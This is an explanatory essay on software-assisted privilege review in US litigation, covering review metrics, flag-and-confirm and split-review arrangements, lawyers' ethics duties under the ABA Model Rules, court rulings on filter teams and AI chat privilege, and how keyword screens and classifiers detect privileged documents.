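# Who Makes the Privilege Call: Human Confirmation and Machine Autonomy in AI-Assisted Privilege Review

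## Privilege review and the part a machine can play in it

In privilege review, a party to a lawsuit checks the documents it is about to give its opponent and removes those the law lets it withhold. Many lawyers still do this by reading the documents one at a time. Others use software to flag documents that look privileged, then read mainly those. How much of the decision the software then makes depends on details of the setup that are easy to overlook.

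### Discovery

Privilege review is part of discovery, the process in which each side of a civil case can demand documents from the other before trial. The requesting party asks for documents, and the producing party must search its own files and hand over what it finds. Handing over the documents is called production. In most cases, each side takes both roles at some point.

A request describes the documents it seeks, usually by category, and the producing party then looks for all documents that fit, which are called responsive. In their survey *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*, the information scientists Oard and Webber (2013) point out that under the US federal rules a document need only be relevant to the request, whether or not it matters to the outcome. The law requires only a reasonable search, at an expense proportionate to what is at stake. Most countries outside the common-law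 world have no comparable process. A party to a German lawsuit, for example, can demand only documents that it can identify individually.

Privilege is a large exception to the duty to hand over documents. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which the University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* reprints, allows discovery of "any nonprivileged matter" that is relevant and proportional to the needs of the case. The opponent is therefore not entitled to a privileged document, however relevant it is.

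Before producing documents, a party works out which ones are responsive and then checks those for privilege, often in a separate pass because a privilege call takes legal training as well as knowledge of the subject. It normally lists the documents it withholds in a privilege log for the other side. This process was slow but manageable with paper. The National Law Review's *AI, eDiscovery, and Privilege* (2026) notes that a single corporate case can now involve millions of emails, chat messages and cloud files, all of which raise the same question of privilege that paper documents did.

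### What privilege protects

"Privilege" here covers two protections, both defined in Federal Rule of Evidence 502, in the University of Iowa's *Article V. Privileges (Rules 501-502)*. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between attorney and client. Its purpose is to let clients speak frankly to their lawyers. Work-product protection covers material prepared in anticipation of litigation or for trial. It exists so that one side cannot build its case by reading the other side's preparation.

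The details matter more than the definitions for anyone who has to sort documents. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Protection of Privileged ESI* (2016), which lawyers drafted with the participation of judges ("ESI" is electronically stored information), finds four elements of attorney-client privilege that jurisdictions generally share:

1. There is a communication.
2. It passes between privileged persons, meaning the client, the lawyer and certain people who work for either.
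3. They make it in confidence and keep it that way.
4. Its purpose is to get or give legal help.

The privilege protects the communication but not the facts in it. An engineer's email to the company's lawyer about a cracked valve may be privileged, but the opponent can still ask about the crack.

Work-product protection is broader than attorney-client privilege in one respect, because it can cover material that no lawyer touched if a party or its representative prepared it in anticipation of litigation. It is also weaker, because an opponent can obtain factual work product by showing a substantial need for it and no way to get the equivalent without undue hardship, though a lawyer's own opinions and theories have near-absolute protection. Showing a privileged communication to almost any outsider generally ends attorney-client privilege, whereas work product loses its protection only when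 it reaches an adversary or someone likely to pass it to one. That difference matters little in discovery, because the recipient is the adversary.

A lawyer's name in the "To" line does not determine whether a message is privileged. A memo from an in-house lawyer about a business matter is not privileged, while an email between two employees can be in some jurisdictions if it meets the other elements of privilege. A privileged message can lose its privilege when someone forwards it to an outsider, and the copy under review may not show that this happened. Whoever makes the call has to work out what the message was for and who else saw it, and the text alone often does not answer either question.

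### Two ways to get it wrong

The producing party can withhold an ordinary document, or it can release a privileged one.

Over-claiming means withholding ordinary documents as privileged. It deprives the other side of evidence it has a right to, but the withholding party still has the documents and can produce them if someone notices the mistake. The privilege log exists partly to make such mistakes noticeable. Rule 26 requires a party to describe what it withholds in enough detail for the other side to assess the claim.

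A privileged document released by mistake is harder to deal with because somebody on the other side may have read it. The rules let the producing party demand it back, which is called clawback. Once that party gives notice, the recipient must return, sequester or destroy the document and may not use it until the claim is resolved. The producing party may still lose the privilege, which lawyers call waiver, if a court finds that it took too little care. A judge can prevent this in advance with a Rule 502(d) order, under which disclosure in the case does not waive privilege.

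But a court order cannot make the opponent forget what it has read. Oard and Webber draw on the literature on hindsight bias to suggest that a party that has seen privileged material may be unable to think about the case as it did before. They present this as an inference, not a measured effect. Still, it is hard to see what a court could do about it other than remove the people who read the document.

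Disclosing a privileged document is harder to undo than wrongly withholding an ordinary one, but it can do less harm. A leaked email that sets the time of a call with counsel may do no harm, while an ordinary document that is withheld and never challenged could have decided the case. Leaks can also happen when the review is done well. The Sedona Conference considers it difficult, if not impossible, to keep every privileged document out of a large electronic production, even with the best processes and technology.

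### Measuring a screen: an example with 1,000 documents

Suppose a producing party has 1,000 responsive documents, 50 of which are privileged. Its software flags 100 of the 1,000, meaning it marks them as possibly privileged so that a lawyer will look at them. The other 900 are the unflagged set. Of the 100 flagged documents, 40 are privileged.

| | Privileged | Not privileged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
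| Flagged | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Unflagged | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Richness is the share of the collection that is privileged, here 50 of 1,000 documents, or 5%. It does not depend on the software. Recall is the share of privileged documents that the software flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are privileged, here 40 of 100, or 40%. Elusion is the share of unflagged documents that are privileged, here 10 of 900, or about 1.1%.

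Recall and precision trade off against each other. Software that flagged all 1,000 documents would have perfect recall but only 5% precision, and reviewers would still have to read everything. If it flagged only the most obvious letter of legal advice, it would have perfect precision but 2% recall. A missed document is harder to undo than a false flag, so it makes sense to accept many false flags to miss fewer documents. Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026), a law firm's account of using one such product, reports that the vendor markets the product on that basis.

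Aron Ahmadia and colleagues, in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy's *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (2026), describe recall as completeness and precision as accuracy. In ordinary speech, "accuracy" more often means the share of all calls that are right, which is nearly useless for judging privilege review. In the example, the software classifies 930 of 1,000 documents correctly, or 93%, but a program that never flagged anything would classify 950 correctly, or 95%.

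Elusion has a similar weakness. People like it because it is easy to estimate: draw a random sample from the unflagged set, have a lawyer read it, and count the privileged documents. But it depends heavily on richness, as the arithmetic makes plain:

elusion = richness × (1 − recall) ÷ (share of documents left unflagged)

With the numbers above, elusion is 0.05 × 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.011. If only 10 of 1,000 documents were privileged and the software flagged nothing, elusion would be slightly lower, at 1%, but recall would be zero. If 9,000 company newsletters were added to the original collection and the original software correctly left them unflagged, elusion would fall to about 0.1%, but the same ten privileged documents would still be in the unflagged set. Oard and Webber warn that when few documents are relevant, a search can find none of them and still have low elusion.

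### Four arrangements

Software can enter the review in four ways, in rising order of what it may do without a lawyer.

The most cautious approach is ranked full review, in which software scores each document for how likely it is to be privileged and lawyers still read them all. The scores affect the order in which documents are read and who reads them. On a podcast by the law firm Reed Smith, Therese Craparo describes a case like this with tens of millions of documents. The firm used technology-assisted review (TAR), which is software that lawyers train or instruct to classify or rank documents. Documents with high scores went straight to a privilege team. Reviewers working through the rest could see each document's score, and the lawyers later used the scores to look for anything privileged that had slipped into the outgoing sets. The saving is limited because, as her colleague Samantha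 Walsh says, "you still have to review everything" after the model has run.

Under flag-and-confirm, lawyers read only the flagged documents and decide whether each one is privileged, a step known as confirmation. Unflagged documents are produced to the requesting party without that review. The flagging software can be as simple as a keyword search. *CNN Application in Detection of Privileged Documents in Legal Document Review* (2021) describes a common version in which documents that contain terms such as "attorney" or "counsel" count as potentially privileged, and counsel reviews them to confirm.

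In split review, software sorts documents into clear and doubtful cases, and lawyers read the doubtful ones. Arnold & Porter's account comes close to this. The firm used Relativity's aiR for Privilege, which sorts documents into categories with a large language model. Lawyers sampled the documents classified as privileged or not privileged, but found that the categories in between needed fuller human reading. One of these contained messages to or from an attorney with no apparent legal advice, and another contained documents with legal jargon but no apparent attorney. The firm treats the sampling as a check on the software and insists that human review remains necessary, so it would probably reject the description "software decides the clear cases". But when lawyers only sample a category, the software's classification determines whether the unsampled documents are withheld or produced.

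Under full automation, the software withholds or releases documents by itself, and no lawyer reviews them individually. This approach remains mostly a reference point. LegalTech News' *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (January 2026) told readers not to expect a broad shift that year to generative AI as the main tool for privilege determinations.

The table applies the four arrangements to the same 1,000 documents. For split review, the assumed results from the software are 30 documents clearly privileged, 820 clearly not privileged, and 150 doubtful.

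| Arrangement | Lawyers read for privilege | Software alone releases | Software alone withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked full review | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Flag-and-confirm | 100 | 900 | 0 |
| Split review | 150 | 820 | 30 |
| Full automation | 0 | 900 | 100 |

Software makes an autonomous call when it withholds or releases a document that no person has read. Split review ranks above flag-and-confirm in autonomy because it also lets the software withhold documents unread. Even so, on these numbers the software decides fewer documents under split review, 850 against 900, and lawyers read 50% more. If the doubtful category is wide enough, split review could be safer against leaks than flag-and-confirm.

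### What "augmentation" leaves to the machine

In flag-and-confirm, the lawyer decides only on the 100 flagged documents, though practitioners usually describe the process as augmentation, in which the software helps and the lawyer decides. Suppose the lawyer never makes a mistake. She withholds the 40 privileged documents in the flagged set and clears the other 60 for release, but the ten privileged documents in the unflagged set still go to the opponent. Recall is 80% both before and after her review. She could change it only by wrongly clearing a privileged document, which would lower it.

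Because lawyers check only the documents the software flags, they catch ordinary documents flagged by mistake before any harm is done, but they have no later step at which to catch privileged documents the software misses. Confirmation therefore guards well against over-claiming privilege but does nothing to prevent leaks from the unflagged set, which are harder to undo. There is no reason to assume that the unflagged set contains no privileged documents. Gronvall (2019), in *An Empirical Study of the Application of Machine Learning and Keyword Terms*, observes that without detailed knowledge of the data, nobody can write a keyword list that finds all the privileged material.

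A defender of the arrangement can reply that lawyers do decide about the unflagged documents in bulk, because they choose the software, set how readily it flags, and can sample what it leaves unflagged. This gives lawyers real control over the rate of error, which may well be enough, but no lawyer has formed a view on any particular unflagged document.

The word "augmentation" can describe arrangements that differ in whether people also review the documents the software doesn't flag. Craparo says of TAR that "it's augmenting human review", and later, of AI tools generally, that "you're not asking the AI to make a decision for you." That holds in the case she describes, because reviewers also went through the documents with lower scores. The National Law Review article also describes tools that "flag potentially protected documents for human review", but it lists among their benefits a dramatic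 cut in the number of documents an attorney must read. If those tools do the privilege screening, lawyers don't read the documents the software has cleared.

The LegalTech News article contains this ambiguity. It predicts that generative AI will not replace human judgment in deciding what is responsive but "will augment it everywhere else", including in privilege screening. It does not, however, expect AI to take over privilege determinations. These statements are consistent as long as a lawyer makes the determination after the screening, which happens for flagged documents, but there may be no later privilege decision for unflagged ones. If people still make the responsiveness calls, as the article expects, someone has at least opened the unflagged documents, though perhaps not with privilege in mind. But Arnold & Porter describes the use of TAR for responsiveness as commonplace, and when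 software handles both stages, a privileged email can reach the other side before any lawyer for the producing party has read it in the review.

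## Who may make a privilege call: lawyers' duties and the limits on delegating them

Federal procedure does not settle who must decide, for a producing party, that a document is privileged. People who think a machine may not decide usually rely on the rules of professional conduct, which bind lawyers whatever tools they use. Each US state has its own rules, nearly all based on the American Bar Association's (ABA) Model Rules of Professional Conduct. A lawyer who breaks her state's rules risks discipline, including the loss of her license in serious cases. She may also be sued for malpractice, which has a separate legal test.

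Five of the Model Rules bear on privilege tools. None mentions artificial intelligence, so the ABA's ethics committee and the state bars have had to work out how the rules apply. Their opinions are influential but advisory.

### What the five rules require

Rule 1.1 requires competence, meaning the legal knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that the work reasonably needs, but it does not prescribe a method. The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 08-451* (2008), on outsourcing, says there is "no unique blueprint" for competent service. A lawyer may do all the work herself, use a team of junior lawyers and assistants, or hire outside providers.

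Rule 1.1 requires a lawyer to know what she is relying on, though not to read every document. A comment to the rule adds that lawyers should keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology. For a privilege tool, that means knowing whether it reads attachments as well as covering emails, and whether anyone has given it the names of the client's lawyers, including any who left years ago or sometimes wrote from a private address. A lawyer who doesn't know these things has little basis for trusting the tool's judgment on the documents it left unflagged.

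Rule 1.6(c) requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to prevent the inadvertent or unauthorized disclosure of information relating to the representation, and it is the rule that most directly covers the release of privileged documents from the unflagged set. The comments list factors to weigh, including the sensitivity of the information, the likelihood of disclosure without further safeguards, and the cost and difficulty of those safeguards. In the earlier example, releasing the ten privileged documents among the 900 unflagged ones would not by itself put the lawyer in breach, because the test is whether she made reasonable efforts to prevent it. Reading all 900 would take a few days, so in a sensitive case it is hard to see a good reason to skip that step. Reading 900,000 could cost more than the case is worth, and a random sample plus some targeted searches may be all that is reasonable.

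Rule 5.1 covers the supervision of other lawyers, such as the associate who configures the tool or the contract attorney who confirms its flags, and Rule 5.3 covers the supervision of nonlawyers. Both require the supervising lawyer to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the work meets professional standards. Under the American Bar Association's *Rule 5.3 Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance* (2022), a lawyer is also responsible for a nonlawyer's misconduct if she orders or knowingly ratifies it. A partner or direct supervisor is responsible too if she learns of the misconduct while there is still time to limit the damage and takes no reasonable action.

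Whether software counts as a nonlawyer is less clear, because Rule 5.3 is about the conduct of a "person". But the comments extend the rule to some outside services. In the version that the North Dakota Courts publish, the examples of outside help include a company hired to build a litigation database and an internet service that stores client files. In both cases the lawyer must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the service is compatible with her own obligations. The effort required depends on the provider's experience and reputation and on the nature of the work. The ABA revised its comments on outside help in 2012. According to the ABA Journal's *Changes to Model Ethics Rules Clarify Lawyers' Obligations When Using Outsourcing*, the commission behind the changes called them "neither an endorsement nor a rejection" of outsourcing.

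The definition makes little practical difference. Suppose a sample shows that the tool misses messages from a newly hired in-house lawyer, and the partner in charge sends the production out that evening anyway. If a paralegal had done the screening, the partner might be responsible for the paralegal's conduct under Rule 5.3. With software, there may be no other person whose conduct she could be responsible for, but sending the documents out despite knowing about the problem looks like a clear failure to make reasonable efforts under Rule 1.6(c).

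Rule 5.5 forbids lawyers to help anyone practice law without a license, but in practice it allows a great deal of delegation. A comment in the American Bar Association's *Model Rule 5.5* permits a lawyer to delegate functions to paraprofessionals as long as she supervises the work and retains responsibility for it. A similar Texas comment, reprinted in the University of Houston Law Center's *Law Firms and Associations*, also requires the lawyer to keep a direct relationship with the client. North Dakota's rule lets a lawyer delegate most tasks to a legal assistant, but the lawyer remains responsible for the work product. These provisions concern people, but if a paralegal can sort documents for privilege under a lawyer's supervision, it would be odd for Rule 5.5 to bar software from doing the same. The rule would be a more serious obstacle for a vendor that sold finished privilege decisions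 with no lawyer responsible for them.

### Formal Opinion 512 and the word "solely"

The ABA committee's main statement on AI is Formal Opinion 512, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools*, from July 2024. It is about tools that generate text, such as large language models, though its reasoning on competence applies just as well to older classifiers. The committee opened with electronic discovery as a well-known use of AI, and described it as including separating out privileged documents.

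Two passages in the opinion are in tension. In one, the committee warned lawyers against "relying solely" on a generative tool for tasks that call for professional judgment, such as giving clients legal advice and negotiating their claims. In the other, it said that a lawyer who uses a tool to summarize a large number of long contracts need not read them all to check the results if she has already compared the tool's summaries of a smaller subset with the contracts and found them accurate. How much checking she must do depends on the tool and the task. The committee thought that a tool built for legal work might need less, particularly if the lawyer had good experience with it.

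A privilege call seems to take professional judgment. The Texas comment defines the essence of that judgment as the trained ability to relate general law to a client's specific problem, and deciding whether an email sought legal or commercial advice requires that ability on a small scale. Some calls are trivial. Anyone can see without legal training that a cafeteria menu is not privileged, even if the mail system has added a confidentiality notice. But a tool that releases documents by itself will make the hard calls too, unless someone has set it up to send them to a lawyer.

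An autonomous call relies solely on the tool if each document is considered separately, because no person has read the document. It may not if the review is considered as a whole, since a lawyer has chosen the tool, tested it and decided how far to trust it. The contract example supports the second reading. The lawyer in that example also relies on the tool's account of documents that no one has checked individually, and the committee accepted this because she had tested the tool first.

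The analogy is imperfect. A lawyer working from a summary can normally check the contract if something looks odd before she advises anyone. Releasing a document to the opponent is the final step, and in that respect it is closer to the committee's examples of what a tool may not do alone.

Testing on a subset is also less informative for privilege review than for contract summaries. Every contract tested yields a summary to check, but most documents in a privilege review are not privileged, so a small test contains few that are. If 5% of the documents are privileged, a random sample of 100 will contain about five privileged ones. A tool with only 75% recall would still flag all five about 24% of the time (0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24). Good results on earlier cases don't fully make up for this, because privilege often depends on who the client's lawyers were and what they were doing, and both change from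 case to case.

Together, the two passages forbid unsupervised calls but do not clearly forbid autonomous ones. A lawyer who runs a tool on a collection and produces whatever it leaves unflagged, with no testing, has relied solely on the tool under either reading. A lawyer who has tested the tool properly on the same collection, and has had lawyers read the doubtful documents, can reasonably argue that she has not relied solely on it. The question is unsettled because the committee did not discuss releasing unread documents to an opponent.

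State bars have mostly followed the same approach. In Opinion 705 (February 2025), the Professional Ethics Committee for the State Bar of Texas permits lawyers to use generative AI but expects them to understand the tool, protect client confidences and verify what it produces. The Oregon State Bar's Formal Opinion 2025-205 (early 2025) applies the existing duties of competence, confidentiality and supervision to AI tools. Both opinions cover AI in legal practice generally, and neither specifies how many documents a lawyer must read in a privilege review. The Texas duty to verify probably doesn't require lawyers to check every output, although it could be read that way. Such a requirement would defeat the purpose of using a tool to sort a million emails, and the committee would probably have stated it explicitly.

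### Contract reviewers already make these calls

Long before language models, litigators hired temporary lawyers and outside companies to make first privilege calls. A 2008 American Bar Association opinion found that outsourcing is not unethical in itself. One of its examples is a small firm that brings in additional lawyers to review and analyze documents in a large case. The hiring lawyer must delegate to competent people and oversee the project "adequately and appropriately", but the opinion does not require her to reread what the reviewers have cleared.

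The committee advised the lawyer to consider checking references, interviewing the principal lawyers on the project, and investigating the security of the provider's premises and computer network, and perhaps how it disposes of its trash. She should verify that the provider does not also work for the client's adversary on the same or a related matter. The committee called written confidentiality agreements "strongly advisable". If the reviewers trained abroad, she should find out whether their legal education is comparable to that in the United States. If it is not, she should scrutinize their work more closely and perhaps treat them as nonlawyers.

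Most of this applies easily to software. Instead of conducting an interview, the lawyer can test the software on the client's own documents, and she will probably learn more. On the question about adversaries, she can ask whether the vendor also hosts the other side's files and, if so, how it keeps them separate from her client's. The advice about unfamiliar training also seems to apply, since the less a lawyer can tell about how a reviewer learned to make privilege calls, the more closely she should examine the results.

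The opinion sets stricter requirements for client disclosure and consent. In 1988 the committee had held that a firm ordinarily need not tell a client about a temporary lawyer it closely supervises, but must tell the client and seek consent if the temporary lawyer will work independently. In 2008 it added that in a typical outsourcing arrangement, where the firm has less control, confidential information may not leave the firm without the client's informed consent. The client's claim to be asked seems to grow stronger as supervision loosens. An autonomous privilege call is about as loosely supervised as a single decision can be, and the privilege belongs to the client. By that reasoning, a lawyer who plans to produce documents that no one has read for privilege should first tell the client and explain the chance that some privileged documents will be produced. The same would hold if an ordinary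 keyword screen made the call.

When contract reviewers do the work, a person looks at each document. That person may be tired, paid by the hour and new to the client, but she can still notice something nobody told her to look for. Software errors are more systematic. If the tool has no information that a certain consultant worked for the legal department, it may miss every message that depends on that fact, whereas fifty reviewers would probably miss some and catch others. But a systematic error is easier to fix once someone finds it. The 2008 opinion gives no reason to think that human reading has ethical value apart from the errors it prevents. If it has none, the comparison between reviewers and software depends on their error rates, which have to be measured.

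### The Fourth Circuit on who decides privilege

The strongest judicial language about who may make privilege calls comes from a criminal investigation. In June 2019, fifteen federal agents searched a Baltimore law firm for six hours. They sought material about one of its lawyers and one client, both under investigation, and copied the lawyer's entire email file. Of about 52,000 emails, only 116 were to or from that client or contained the client's surname. Many of the others concerned different clients, some of whom the same US Attorney's office was investigating or prosecuting.

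To keep privileged material from the prosecutors on the case, a magistrate judge had approved a "filter team" of other prosecutors, agents and support staff to sort the files first. If the team decided a document was not privileged, its lawyers could give it directly to the prosecution without asking the law firm or a court. Only documents the team considered privileged or possibly privileged got further scrutiny. Flag-and-confirm review has the same structure, except that software does the first sort.

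Judge King (2019), writing for the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit in *In re Search Warrant Issued June 13, 2019*, rejected the arrangement, mainly on constitutional grounds. Resolving a dispute over whether a document is privileged is a judicial function, and a court may not delegate it to the executive branch, especially when the executive has an interest in the outcome. King considered the problem worse because the protocol allowed paralegals and tax and drug agents to designate documents as nonprivileged. He noted that another federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, had already ruled that nonlawyer agents could not make privilege determinations under a similar protocol.

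A litigant challenging an opponent's software could quote much of this, but the main holding does not apply to a party that reviews its own files. Such a party exercises no judicial power when it makes a first decision about its own documents, and a court becomes involved only if someone contests a privilege claim. King observed that if the government had used a subpoena instead of a search warrant, the law firm would have conducted the privilege review. The firm could presumably have used paralegals, under the supervision rules described above.

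The conflict of interest is different too. King compared the filter team to a fox in charge of a henhouse, an image from an earlier Sixth Circuit case. The team worked for the government, which wanted evidence, so it might take a narrow view of privilege. A producing party is instead tempted to claim too much. Its software may be bad at finding privileged documents, but the opposing party does not control the review.

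Judge Rushing joined the opinion and wrote a concurrence that narrows the ruling further. After the law firm went to court, the trial judge had changed the protocol so that nothing could go to the prosecution without the firm's consent or a court order. Rushing pointed out that the majority did not suggest that the modified protocol usurped a judicial function. On her account, the constitutional fault lay in letting the filter team make the final decision on what went to the prosecution, not in letting it do the sorting.

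Some of the reasoning does carry over, mainly the part about harm. King treated an adversary's reading of privileged files as irreparable harm and stressed that filter teams make mistakes even when every member is a trained lawyer. In the prosecution of Manuel Noriega, a filter team gave investigators tapes of attorney-client conversations, and in a more recent Maryland case another team disclosed thousands of potentially privileged documents. Such errors show that screening is risky whoever does it, which is a reason to check the documents a screen clears, but they hardly support preferring people to machines.

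A later Fourth Circuit case more closely resembled review by software. Agents had seized 23 electronic devices from a man the court called John Doe, and a magistrate judge approved a protocol that began by running a comprehensive list of privilege-related search terms over all the records. Doe wanted to review the material himself before the prosecutors saw it. The court dismissed the appeal because it had no jurisdiction at that stage, as Judge Richardson (2024) explained in *In re Search Warrants Issued February 18, 2022*, so it did not decide whether the protocol adequately protected Doe's privilege.

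### Who else can see what the tool reads

Using a privilege tool can expose privileged documents to its vendor before production to the opponent starts. If the vendor is allowed to keep the documents, train its models on them or show them to others, the lawyer has a problem under Rule 1.6(c) and may also put the privilege itself at risk. Two rulings from February 2026 bear on this, although neither concerned document review.

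The first involved Bradley Heppner, an executive facing fraud charges in New York. He had used Claude, Anthropic's AI system, to prepare reports on his possible defenses, though his lawyers had not told him to. FBI agents found about 31 documents recording these exchanges when they searched his home. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) held that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection covered them. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that the exchanges were not confidential. Under the privacy policy that users accepted, Anthropic collected their prompts and Claude's answers, used the data for training, and reserved the right to disclose it to third parties, including government authorities.

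The most important part for document review is a footnote about counsel's suggestion that some of what Heppner typed in came from his lawyers and was already privileged. Rakoff answered that, even if so, Heppner had waived the privilege by sharing the information with Claude and Anthropic. A lawyer who uploads a client's privileged emails to a consumer chatbot on similar terms, to ask whether they are privileged, would invite the same waiver argument for each email.

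The case for privilege is stronger with a contracted review platform. Rakoff wrote that if counsel had directed Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have functioned like a trained professional acting as the lawyer's agent, within the privilege. A tool that a law firm selects and runs for a case fits that description more closely than Heppner's use of Claude did, especially if the contract forbids training on the data and disclosing it to others. But Rakoff did not have to decide the point. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *When AI Meets Privilege* (2026) notes that he also did not address how using a private AI tool created by lawyers or a legal department might change the analysis.

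The second ruling, issued the same day Rakoff announced his decision in court, went the other way. In *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.*, Anthony Patti (2026), a magistrate judge in Michigan, refused to make a plaintiff without a lawyer hand over material about her use of AI tools in her lawsuit. He found the request both too late and aimed at material that was not discoverable. As a fallback, he also considered the material protected work product. Using ChatGPT had not waived the protection, because waiver requires disclosure to an adversary or in a way likely to reach one, and he wrote that generative AI programs are "tools, not persons".

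The two rulings conflict on some points, notably whether work-product protection covers what a party prepares without a lawyer, but they are easier to reconcile on waiver. Patti applied the more forgiving test for work product, and he cited authority that voluntary disclosure to a third party waives attorney-client privilege. A privilege review includes both work product and attorney-client communications, so the lawyer has to satisfy the stricter test. Beyond its remark about tools, *Warner* offers little reassurance about the old emails between the client and its counsel.

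The ABA committee had taken a compatible position on confidentiality in Opinion 512. Before putting client information into a tool that learns from what users enter, a lawyer needs the client's informed consent, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. The lawyer should also read the terms of use and the privacy policy, or consult someone who has. Even if a tool identifies nearly every privileged document, terms that don't protect confidentiality could damage the privilege in every document it reads.

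### Supervising the process

The argument that lawyers decide about unflagged documents in bulk can also be used to defend autonomous calls under these rules. A lawyer supervises the process when she defines what counts as privileged in the case, decides which documents are too doubtful to leave to the tool, and stops the production if a sample reveals a problem, even though she does not supervise each decision. On this view, she exercises professional judgment earlier and at a different level. Partners have long supervised large review teams in roughly this way, without being expected to read every document.

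The usual reply is that judgment about a method can't replace judgment about a document. A lawyer who has never seen an email has not considered what it was for. She may also have to sign for the result, since Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a signature on discovery responses. This reply has merit, particularly for the documents that matter most. If a review released a general counsel's frank memo about the company's chances in the lawsuit, the client would take little comfort in knowing that the review process was well designed.

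But most people who make this reply would not accept what it implies. If the duty of judgment attaches to every document, a lawyer breaches it by reading only flagged documents, or by running a list of search terms and producing whatever does not match. These practices are ordinary, and the ABA committee described software that separates out privileged documents without suggesting that it was improper. A person who defends flag-and-confirm already accepts that a lawyer may supervise the process for releasing documents instead of reading each one, and releasing a document is riskier than withholding it. It would be strange for that person to insist on principle that a lawyer read each document before the software may withhold it.

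The process view therefore seems the better reading of the Model Rules, though no authority described here has squarely adopted it for privilege. Under that view, the lawyer must actually have made "reasonable efforts", and a vendor's assurance that the tool is accurate doesn't count as a test. If she never looked at any of the unflagged documents, she can't say she supervised the tool's calls on them, even if she read the flagged ones carefully.

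## How software picks out documents that may be privileged

A lawyer who supervises a privilege screen needs to know what information the screen uses, because it cannot act on anything else. Keyword screens search for names and words that suggest a lawyer was involved. Classifiers learn from documents that lawyers have already marked as privileged or not. The newest tools give a language model instructions and a list of the people in the case and their roles.

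### Why privilege is harder to detect than relevance

Privilege can cover any subject and depends on who was writing to whom and why, whereas relevance depends mostly on a document's subject, which usually shows in its words. In *Relativity aiR for Privilege*, a white paper promoting one of the newer tools, the document-review company Relativity gives the example of a draft that is not privileged when it passes between two executives but may become privileged if an in-house lawyer sends it as part of her legal advice.

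Gabriel, Paskach and Sharpe (2013) point out in *The Challenge and Promise of Predictive Coding for Privilege* that a "privileged and confidential" label is no real indicator of privilege, and that some of the facts that determine privilege do not appear in a document's text.

An invented email makes the methods easier to compare. Paul Novak, an engineer at a valve maker, writes to Ruth Adler, one of the company's in-house lawyers:

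> You asked what we knew about the cracked valve before the March shipment. The test report is attached. Should we tell the customer now, or does that hurt us if they sue?

The email is almost certainly privileged, since an employee is asking the company's lawyer for legal advice in confidence. The test report probably is not privileged, because it is an ordinary business record and sending it to a lawyer does not change that.

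### Keyword screens

In a keyword screen, the legal team writes a list of terms, and the software flags every document that contains at least one. According to Gronvall, the terms usually include the names and email addresses of known lawyers, the web domains of outside law firms, and phrases such as "prepared at the request of counsel". The list in Gronvall's study had more than 5,500 terms.

Many search terms end in a wildcard, which matches any ending. "Priv\*" finds "privilege" and "privileged", but also "private", and "confid\*" finds "confident" as well as "confidential". A search for a lawyer named Smith or Brown also finds everyone else with that surname. Email footers cause more false flags, because many employees who are not lawyers use mail programs that add a confidentiality notice to every message.

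The screen misses a document when the list is incomplete. In one matter that Gronvall describes, the legal team had left a law firm off a carefully checked list. A classifier later found more than 100 privileged documents that matched no term on the list.

Novak's email contains none of the usual legal words, so the screen flags it only if Adler's name or address is on the list. If the team reused a list from an earlier case, made before Adler joined the company, the email goes to the opponent. The team could add the word "sue", but then the screen would also flag the mail of anyone called Sue.

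### Classifiers trained on lawyers' decisions

A classifier learns from examples, so nobody has to choose search terms in advance. Lawyers read a set of training documents and code each one as privileged or not. The software finds which words are more common in the privileged ones, then gives every unread document a score, often from 0 to 100. The legal team picks a cutoff and reads the documents that score above it.

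Logistic regression, a common and simple method, gives each word a positive or negative weight, adds up the weights of the words in the document, and converts the total *z* into a probability:

score = 100 ÷ (1 + e^−z)

Suppose the starting value is −3, "sue" adds 2, "asked" adds 0.5, "customer" subtracts 0.5, and the other words in Novak's email add nothing. The total is −1, which gives a score of about 27. A lawyer would read the email if the cutoff were 20, but it would go out unread if the cutoff were 40. Lowering the cutoff raises recall but gives the lawyers more ordinary documents to read.

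Good training examples are hard to get because privileged documents are rare. Gabriel and colleagues report that 2.7% of documents across 51 matters were privileged. At that rate, lawyers who read 1,000 random documents would find only about 27 privileged ones for training the software.

One solution is to start with a model trained on an earlier case. Gronvall and his co-authors trained a model on 1,338 documents from a similar matter, half of them privileged. They applied it to the new collection and gave lawyers the 1,000 highest-scoring documents with their related attachments and emails, 1,583 in all. The lawyers coded 1,400 of these as privileged, and the team used the whole set to help train a new model. Some of what marks a privileged document evidently carries over between cases. But the highest-scoring documents are the easiest ones, so this result gives no information about privileged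 documents that the earlier model scored low. *An Empirical Study on Transfer Learning for Privilege Review* (Zhao, Ye and Yang, 2021) tested the same idea on three real datasets, using BERT, an early language model that takes account of a word's context, among other models.

Classifiers can also filter out false hits from a keyword screen. *CNN Application in Detection of Privileged Documents in Legal Document Review* describes a separate model for each of four common terms, including "legal" and "counsel\*". Each model takes a fixed number of words on either side of its term as input and scores that one occurrence. A document's score is the highest score among its occurrences. This method can distinguish "legal" in a request for advice from "legal" in a footer, but it cannot find Novak's email, which contains none of the four terms.

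Many classifiers work only on the body of the document. Gabriel and colleagues illustrate their text cleaning with a real email from an outside lawyer to the energy company Enron about an environmental permit. The cleaned version keeps the subject line and the message but drops the sender, the recipients and the confidentiality notice. This prevents the notice from causing false flags, but it also removes the names, which are the best evidence that a lawyer was involved.

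*Detecting Privileged Documents by Ranking Connected Network Entities* (Zhang, Qin and Huber-Fliflet, 2025) scores people by whom they email. Known lawyers start with a score of 1 and everyone else with 0. Each person's new score is 30% of the old one plus 70% of the average score of the people they are linked to. If a person has fewer than ten links, the software still divides by ten to get that average, so someone with only two or three contacts cannot score very high.

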